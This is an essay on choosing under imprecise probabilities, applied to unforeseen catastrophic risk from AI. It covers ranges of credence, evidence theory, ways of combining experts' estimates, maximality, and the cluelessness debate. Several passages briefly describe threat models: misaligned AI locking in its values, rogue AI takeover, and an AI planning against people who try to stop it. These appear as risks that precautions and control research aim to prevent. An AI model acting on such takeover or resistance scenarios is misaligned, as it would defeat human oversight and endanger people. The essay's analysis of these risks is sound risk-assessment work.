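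White thinks this is absurd. You knew in advance that you would end up with a range of 0 to 100% whatever you saw, so you should have had that range from the start, by the principle that present credences should match expected future ones. Yet everyone agrees your credence in heads should start at 50%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply, which is that every member satisfies the principle individually. For example, a member who is 90% sure of the claim gives heads 90% after seeing the claim, but would have given it 10% after seeing the denial. The average is 50%, where that member started. The problem appears only if we look at the range and ignore who holds which opinion.

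Dilation is still a nuisance in practice, because new information can leave a person less certain about the question she wanted to answer. But it can be the right response to AI news. The restaurant inspector's range of credences that the kitchen was careless widened because she didn't know what the catch-all predicted. An assessor has the same reason to widen her range if she doesn't know whether a frightening AI incident will lead governments to act or shows that control is already failing.

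### Two bets and a free five dollars

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a range. He offers two bets on some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other:

- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know about both bets from the start, and your opinion about rain doesn't change between them. Accepting both guarantees a $5 profit, so rejecting both would be foolish. Someone with a precise credence in rain never rejects both, because Bet A is worth taking if that credence is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%. But if your range is 10% to 80%, some members of your committee favour each bet and others oppose it, so it seems you may reject A and then reject B, giving up a certain $5.

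You could avoid this by betting according to the middle of your range, which is 45%. Elga replies that this removes the point of having a range. If the evidence about the bag is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to require you to value a $100 toothpaste ticket at exactly $45.

In a July 2026 forum discussion of *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, one reader suggested treating the two bets, A and B, as a single choice among four plans. Taking both leaves you better off than taking neither, however the bets turn out, so a sensible person rules out taking neither. Elga had already addressed this idea in the paper. Once you have rejected A, the money you could win or lose on B is the same as if you had never been offered A. He asks why the earlier offer should make it irrational to reject B now if you care only about money.

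Elga (2012) later conceded part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that a person can avoid the trap by judging each option by its lowest expected result across the committee and taking her own later choices into account. She sees that if she accepts A she will also accept B, and that if she rejects A she will end up with nothing, so she accepts both. Oddly, a person who follows this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue, chiefly against Elga, that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

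Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't help the assessor choose a number, because he says that different precise credences may be rational on the same evidence. The range from 0.005% to 18% would then describe the values of u that a reasonable person could adopt, rather than one person's state of mind. It would still be wrong to tell someone who had adopted 3% that the evidence shows u is negligible.

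### Where the endpoints come from

The hardest objection to answer is that the endpoints are as arbitrary as a single number would be. If the evidence doesn't single out 20% for q, it's hard to see how it could single out 5% and 60%. Giving each endpoint its own range doesn't help, because those ranges would need endpoints too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests stopping wherever the model is good enough for its purpose. For example, you can ignore the Moon when you calculate a cannonball's path but not when you predict the tides.

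That is reasonable, but the assessor can do better by connecting each endpoint to an assumption that others can accept or reject. Manski does this in his work on *partial identification*. He starts with what the data show on their own, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each one narrows the answer.

In the earlier example of a city, 10% of people told a survey whether they had been burgled, and none had been. From those answers alone, a researcher can conclude only that between 0 and 90% of the city's people were burgled, because everyone who didn't answer might have been. If 99% had answered and none had been burgled, the range would be 0 to 1%. To get a single figure from the 10% survey, the researcher has to assume something about the people who didn't answer, for instance that they resemble those who did. That assumption may be plausible, but the figure depends almost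 entirely on it.

Some of the assessor's ranges need no judgement. If she hadn't decided how to treat overlaps between her four listed routes, the rules of probability would put their combined risk between 2% and 4%. It would be 2% if the other three happened only when the most likely one did, and 4% if the routes never overlapped. Her range for r does need assumptions, and the table shows what each contributes when q is between 5% and 60%.

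| Assumptions about r | Range for r | Range for u |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 0 to 60% |
| People are scattered and can often intervene, so r is at most 30% | 0 to 30% | 0 to 18% |
| Also, some unlisted developments will involve highly capable AI, so r is at least 0.1% | 0.1% to 30% | 0.005% to 18% |

The table gives real reasons for choosing numbers near 30% and 0.1%, but not for those exact numbers. The assessor still had to use judgement, though a critic can now see which judgement to dispute. Changing the 30% to 20% would lower the top of the last range to 12%, and the threshold would still be well inside that range.

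She could also give each committee member a weight and take an average. With equal weights on the four combinations of the highest and lowest q and r, u would be 4.9%. But then she would be back to a single number, and she would have to justify the weights.

Another drawback of ranges is that nobody knows how to grade them properly. Forecasting contests use scoring rules under which forecasters expect their best score when they report their true credences. No rule that gives a single numerical score can reliably do this for ranges. A forecaster who reports 0 to 100% for everything will never be wrong, so readers have to judge whether a wide range reflects real uncertainty or a wish to avoid commitment.

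### Belief and Plausibility

Evidence theory is another way to represent ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies it to AI. Lohn thinks experts who give a single probability of catastrophe are mixing randomness with ignorance, and that policymakers should ask about the two separately.

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die with three faces you have seen and three you haven't. Of the faces you have seen, one has a star and two are blank. The *Belief* in a star is 1/6, because one face in six is evidence for it. The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, which is what remains after subtracting the two blank faces as evidence against it. The gap of 3/6 comes from the three unseen faces.

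Lohn writes such an opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, N is the strength of the evidence against it, and I is ignorance. The three sum to 1. If a star stands for catastrophe, the triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief equals C, and Plausibility equals C + I.

In ordinary probability, any probability you don't assign to a claim goes to its denial. Lohn contrasts this with an example in which a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation gives you an 80% Belief that he did it. The other 20% is assigned to ignorance rather than to his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

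The distinction is useful for u. Since nobody has described the unlisted developments, there is little direct evidence either that one will cause a catastrophe or that none will. This makes Belief low and Plausibility high. But the same lack of evidence gives a high Plausibility to the claim that some unlisted development will prevent a catastrophe. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, but anyone who uses them that way should also report the Plausibility of an unlisted development preventing a catastrophe.

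### Does the same evidence support 0.1% and 25%?

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn uses the formula:

p = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this approach to the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, the sceptics and the concerned, who put existential risk from AI at about 0.1% and 25% before they debated. He shows that both groups could have given those estimates with the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had a lot of evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group had almost no evidence either way. Lohn doesn't say that the groups thought this way, and the concerned group's remarks about more intelligent species replacing less intelligent ones suggest that it saw more evidence for catastrophe than the sceptics did.

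The formula deserves more suspicion than the triplets. For the die, it gives 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3, which is the share of stars among the faces you have seen, so using it amounts to assuming that the unseen faces are like the seen ones. If each unseen face instead had a 50% chance of being a star, you would expect 2.5 stars on the die, and the probability of rolling one would be 5/12. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but that prior gives 5/12, not 1/3. Laplace's rule of succession would give each unseen face a 2/5 chance, for a total of 11/30. The three answers differ only because they are based on different assumptions about the unseen faces.

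The answers are close together for the die, because you have seen half the faces, but very far apart for the two groups' triplets.

| Group | C | N | I | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 50% |

Under Lohn's formula, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 250. If we instead split each group's ignorance equally, the estimates differ by a factor of two, and the sceptics' estimate is as high as the one Lohn's formula gives the concerned group.

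The formula also fails when there is no evidence on one side. One of Lohn's hypothetical experts has the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], meaning weak evidence for catastrophe, none against it and much ignorance. The formula converts this to a probability of 100%. With complete ignorance, it divides zero by zero.

The assessor can write her range for u as a triplet of 0.005% for, 82% against and just under 18% ignorance. Lohn's formula then gives a u of 0.006%, well under the threshold. Splitting the ignorance equally gives 9%, which is the midpoint of her range and ninety times the threshold. Neither conversion adds any information about AI. Whether u is negligible still depends on how she divides the ignorance, which the principle of indifference failed to settle.

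### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining opinions. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If their remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The other products are 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, so the total conflict is 0.29.

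*Yager's rule* treats conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling* for experts who have judged the same evidence differently. This method multiplies the matching entries, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to sum to 1.

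| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
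| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The two experts said 15% and 20% in every row, yet the Belief in catastrophe ranges from 3% to 32%. Most of the difference comes from how we interpret what they left unsaid, which supports Lohn's case for asking them directly. The choice of rule also matters, and Martin (2022), in a lecture on updating imprecise probabilities, notes that precise probabilities avoid the problem of choosing between rules. Specialists in AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so logarithmic pooling is usually the better way to combine their estimates.

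Dempster's rule can give bizarre results when experts disagree strongly, an objection made famous by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In a version of his example adapted to AI, one expert gives 99% to a recoverable disaster and 1% to a catastrophe, while another gives 99% to no harm and 1% to a catastrophe. The rule discards the outcomes on which they conflict and gives catastrophe 100%, because it is the only outcome neither expert has ruled out.

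Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their paradoxes are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts who state a Belief are still trying to quantify the unknowable, and may be less accurate than when they state probabilities because they have had less practice. His main aim is clearer communication. He cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, who warned that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability. The table illustrates this. If the two experts formed a committee, its range would be 15% to 20%, but Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. Pearl nevertheless thought that the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

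Lohn proposes still asking experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. For unlisted developments, the answers would show whether someone with a low u has a reason to think such developments are safe or has only noticed that nobody can describe a dangerous one.

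## Choosing when the range runs from negligible to large

A range for u of 0.005% to 18% isn't enough for the assessor to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units if an unlisted development would otherwise cause a catastrophe. It saves 100 × u units on average, so it breaks even when u is 1%. Her range includes values above and below 1%, and different decision rules then lead to different choices.

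| Rule | Expected loss without the precaution | Cost with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, u = 3% | 3 | 1 | Take it |
| Maximality | 0.005 to 18 | 1 | Either choice is permitted |
| Worst case | 18 | 1 | Take it |
| Mix, 10% weight on the worst case | 1.8 | 1 | Take it |
| Mix, 5% weight on the worst case | 0.9 | 1 | Skip it |

The best-guess rule is ordinary expected value. It gives a clear answer, but it requires the single number she had trouble justifying. With a best guess of 0.5%, she would skip the precaution.

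Under *maximality*, one option is better than another only if every member of an agent's committee of credences gives it a higher expected value. If neither option is better by this test, she may choose either. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* gives the example of someone whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk runs from 45% to 65%. If a pause that backfired would do as much harm as a successful one would do good, maximality would permit both supporting and opposing a pause. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that the rule is plausible and that many priorities effective altruists have proposed are hard to reconcile with it.

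The worst-case rule uses only the estimate of the committee member who expects the most harm from each option, so it would give the same verdict if the members' estimates ranged from 17% to 18%. The mixed rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. It recommends the precaution once the worst case has a weight of about 5.5%, but the decision-maker has to choose the weight.

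Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, makes the worst-case rule part of a theory of learning. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A hypothesis might, for instance, fix every second digit of a sequence as 0 and allow anything for the others. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. This suits a reasoner who suspects that the whole truth is too complicated to capture in any hypothesis she could write down. But the assessor would still have to decide which distributions to include, and in her case that decision produced the 18%.

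### Precautions have unforeseen effects too

The table assumes that the precaution does only what she intends. But people can fail to foresee the effects of a precaution just as they can fail to foresee a danger, and Grant and Quiggin's evidence that we are unaware of some possibilities applies to both. Let d be the amount by which the precaution's unforeseen effects raise the probability of a loss of 100. Its expected net benefit is then:

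100 × (u − d) − 1

If the assessor were certain that u was 3%, the precaution would be worth taking only if d were below 2%. If she knew only that d was between 0 and 5%, the net benefit would run from +2 to −3, and maximality would again permit either choice. She can therefore be certain that the unlisted risk is thirty times the 0.1% threshold and still not know whether the precaution is worthwhile. Uncertainty about d can also change which choice the worst-case rule favors. If both u and d could be as high as 18%, the rule would favor forgoing the precaution, because the worst expected loss would be 19 with it and 18 without it.

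*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) develops this kind of doubt into a much more general argument about people who want their actions to have the best total consequences for everyone, anywhere and at any time. They have to evaluate futures such as "misaligned AI takes over", a description that covers worlds of very different value, as well as futures that nobody has described.

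DiGiovanni's *unawareness-inclusive expected value* is a way to do this without pretending to be precise:

1. List the hypotheses about the future, and add a catch-all.
2. Divide each into more specific versions and give each version a value. A misaligned system might turn everything within reach into paperclips, for example, or it might leave 1% to humans.
3. Keep every reasonable way of distributing probability over the versions. One distribution might favour the paperclips by 80% to 20%, and another might reverse those figures.
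4. Calculate the action's expected value under each distribution.

Each action then has a set of expected values. Under the maximality rule, as before, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restates the argument in three premises. First, to prefer an action on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves would give it a higher expected value. Second, we can't expect this if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is too coarse for any two actions. He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other. We can still have other reasons to act, such as compassion or a rule against dishonesty.

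### A worked case: research on controlling AI

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He considers four futures: rogue AI systems lock in their values and colonise space, benevolent humans do so, malevolent humans do so, or something else happens. To calculate the value of the research, he multiplies the change in each future's probability by that future's value, then adds the four results.

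In one set of estimates, the research lowers the probability of the rogue future by 2 percentage points. The benevolent future gains 1 point, the malevolent one 0.1 and the catch-all 0.9. If their values are 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the total is:

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of estimates in which a modest change reverses the sign.

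| What the two estimates disagree about | Favourable total | Unfavourable total |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a future under benevolent humans is worth 2 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Whether the research lowers or raises the chance of the rogue future by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Whether 0.2 points taken from the rogue future all go to the benevolent one, or mostly to the catch-all | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

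He says the exact numbers are "pulled out of thin air", which illustrates his point that nobody has evidence for anything more precise. He also rejects averaging them, because the weights would be just as arbitrary.

The assessor can set aside the disagreement over what a benevolent future is worth, because she is trying to prevent human extinction or disempowerment, much as a government tries to protect its citizens. The disagreement matters to someone comparing human civilisation with a civilisation of rogue AI systems on behalf of the whole cosmos. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that maximality permits a very wide variety of actions when beliefs are this imprecise, but suggests that the problem may be the enormous scope of impartial consequentialism rather than maximality itself.

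The other two disagreements do affect her. Control research could make AI companies complacent, or it could prevent a takeover but contribute to a war fought with new weapons, so she should give d a range above zero. However, she only needs to know whether d is more than one percentage point below u, which is much easier to judge than the research's effect on the total value of the future.

### Replies from the 2026 essay competition

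In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, published replies to DiGiovanni's argument, taken from a competition that drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the replies fail, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and credits another, Jesse Clifton, with key points in the argument.

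In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley argues that even someone who accepts imprecise probabilities can rule out many actions. To illustrate, suppose the assessor, leaving side effects aside, could spend 0.6 units on a half-measure that prevents half of the unlisted risk. The full precaution is better than the half-measure if u is above 0.8%, and doing nothing is better if u is below 1.2%. At least one of these alternatives is therefore better whatever u is, but neither is better for every member of her committee, so maximality doesn't exclude the half-measure. If she instead tosses a fair coin to choose between the full precaution and nothing, she also prevents half the risk on average but spends only 0.5 units on average, so every member prefers the coin toss to the half-measure.

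Thornley concludes that she should choose an option that some member ranks first. She could find one by asking what number she would give for u if forced to name one. If she said 3%, she would take the full precaution. Clifton thinks an action that is best for one member has little support, because it may look terrible to others. He also doubts that people can tell which real actions pass the test, and that anyone is obliged to prefer a coin toss. Thornley does seem to have shown that "no action is better than any other" is too strong a conclusion. But the full precaution and doing nothing each rank first for some member, so she can't use the test alone to choose between them.

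Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality lets a single dissenting member turn a clear preference into no preference. He thinks one option can be better than another to a degree. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. Without the precaution, the expected loss runs from nearly 0 to 18, with a midpoint and half-width of about 9. With it, the cost is exactly 1. The score is:

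(9 − 1) / (9 + 0) ≈ 0.89

The score reaches 1 when no member opposes the precaution, so 0.89 is strong support. The score would fall to 0.48 if d could be anything from 0 to 5%, and to −0.06, slightly against the precaution, if d could be as high as 18%.

Clifton replies that the edges of such ranges are so vague that we may not even be able to say how strongly the reasons favour one side. This vagueness hardly matters in the simple case, because lowering the top of the range for u from 18% to 12% only reduces the score to 0.83. It matters a great deal when d also has a wide range, because the sign may then depend on which range has the higher upper end.

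*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, 2026), the other joint second-place essay, proposes setting aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adding up the effects on everyone else. The table gives the welfare of three people under options A and B when nobody knows anything about the probability of rain.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
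| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Only the first person has a clear preference, which is for A. The proposal therefore implies choosing A, even though B gives a higher total in either weather (20 against 11). The essay defends this by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people rather than from totals.

As a judge, DiGiovanni praises the reasoning and says it moved him towards this version of the idea, but he doubts that it will guide action. A donation to prevent malaria, for example, seems to help some people in the far future and harm others. The proposal is even less useful for AI catastrophe, because a precaution changes nearly everyone's chances of surviving. If the precaution's overall effect is unclear, its effect on each person will usually be unclear too, and after a catastrophe there may be no people left to count.

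An older reply is that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out, which would make d zero. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect should change our beliefs about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. That alone doesn't refute the reply, since 50% can be the right credence in heads before a toss even though seeing the result will change it. His stronger point is that we have reasons on both sides and no grounds for thinking they balance exactly. But the assessor doesn't need an exact balance. If u is 3%, she can take the precaution as long as d is below 2%.

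Another critic, Ngo, points out that everyday decisions also have consequences nobody has thought of, yet we still think we can make them. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and he thinks comparisons of total impartial value are well past that point. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) suggests looking for where comparisons begin to fail by starting with a button whose effect on a catastrophe is certain, then adding doubts and ways it could backfire. A well-understood precaution aimed at this century's risks would be closer to that button than a plan to improve the whole future.

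### Can unknown catastrophes count against anything?

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. The same follows from the break-even formula. If the precaution had no side effects and prevented a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, it would break even at 0.1%, the threshold for a nonnegligible u. If the loss were more than 20,000 times the cost, even the assessor's most optimistic committee member would favour the precaution, so it would be the recommended choice under maximality.

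Without some limit, this reasoning leads to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom developed. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You think he almost certainly won't, so he keeps raising the sum, without offering any evidence that he will pay, until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

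A u of 0.1% is far higher than the mugger's odds, and people wear seat belts against much smaller risks. But an argument that combines a u of 0.005% with the loss of trillions of future people starts to resemble the mugging, because nearly all its force comes from the size of the stakes. An assessor worried about this can check whether the precaution would still be worthwhile if she counted only people alive today.

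A related worry is that anyone can say that any action might cause a catastrophe nobody has thought of. Developing a new vaccine might, and so might refusing to develop one. If mere possibility were enough to set the upper end of every range at 100%, the worst-case rule would count equally against both. So such a catastrophe should affect a decision only when there is some reason to think it more likely under one option than the other.

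Fundamental physics is a useful comparison. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Kent (2026) thinks it more likely than most of his colleagues do that future physics will go beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement. He has bet another physicist, Renato Renner, that this will happen by 2040, staking one case of wine against Renner's hundred. The bet is fair at a probability of 1/101, so presumably Kent puts the chance above about 1% and Renner puts it below.

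A discovery of this kind could dramatically affect computing and cryptography, and nobody can rule out that it would also be dangerous. But if its novelty is the only reason to fear it, the chance that it would lead to catastrophe should be very low. If that chance is 0.1% and the chance of the discovery is 1%, the risk is 0.001%, and a precaution would have to prevent a loss of more than 100,000 times its cost to be worthwhile. With a u of 3%, the loss would have to be only about 33 times the cost.

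AI differs from an arbitrary new technology more in r than in q, because new physics could surprise us at least as much. Unlike new physics, an AI system might plan against people who tried to stop it, and many of its surprises would then be harmful. The assessor also gives 4% to routes to catastrophe through AI that have already been described. Anyone who invokes unconceived catastrophes against vaccines or physics needs a comparable argument. The two cases overlap in one respect, since Kent thinks new physics could transform the development of AI. If new physics determined how humanity fares with AI, it would be one of the unlisted developments that q already covers.

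The same standard applies to precautions. The bare possibility that testing AI systems will somehow end in disaster is no reason to stop testing them. A worldwide ban enforced by threats of war deserves a higher d, because people can describe how it might go wrong. The assessor might put d at 0.5% for testing and 5% for the ban. If each precaution cost 1 unit and removed the whole unlisted risk, testing would be worthwhile for any u above 1.5%, and the ban only for u above 6%.
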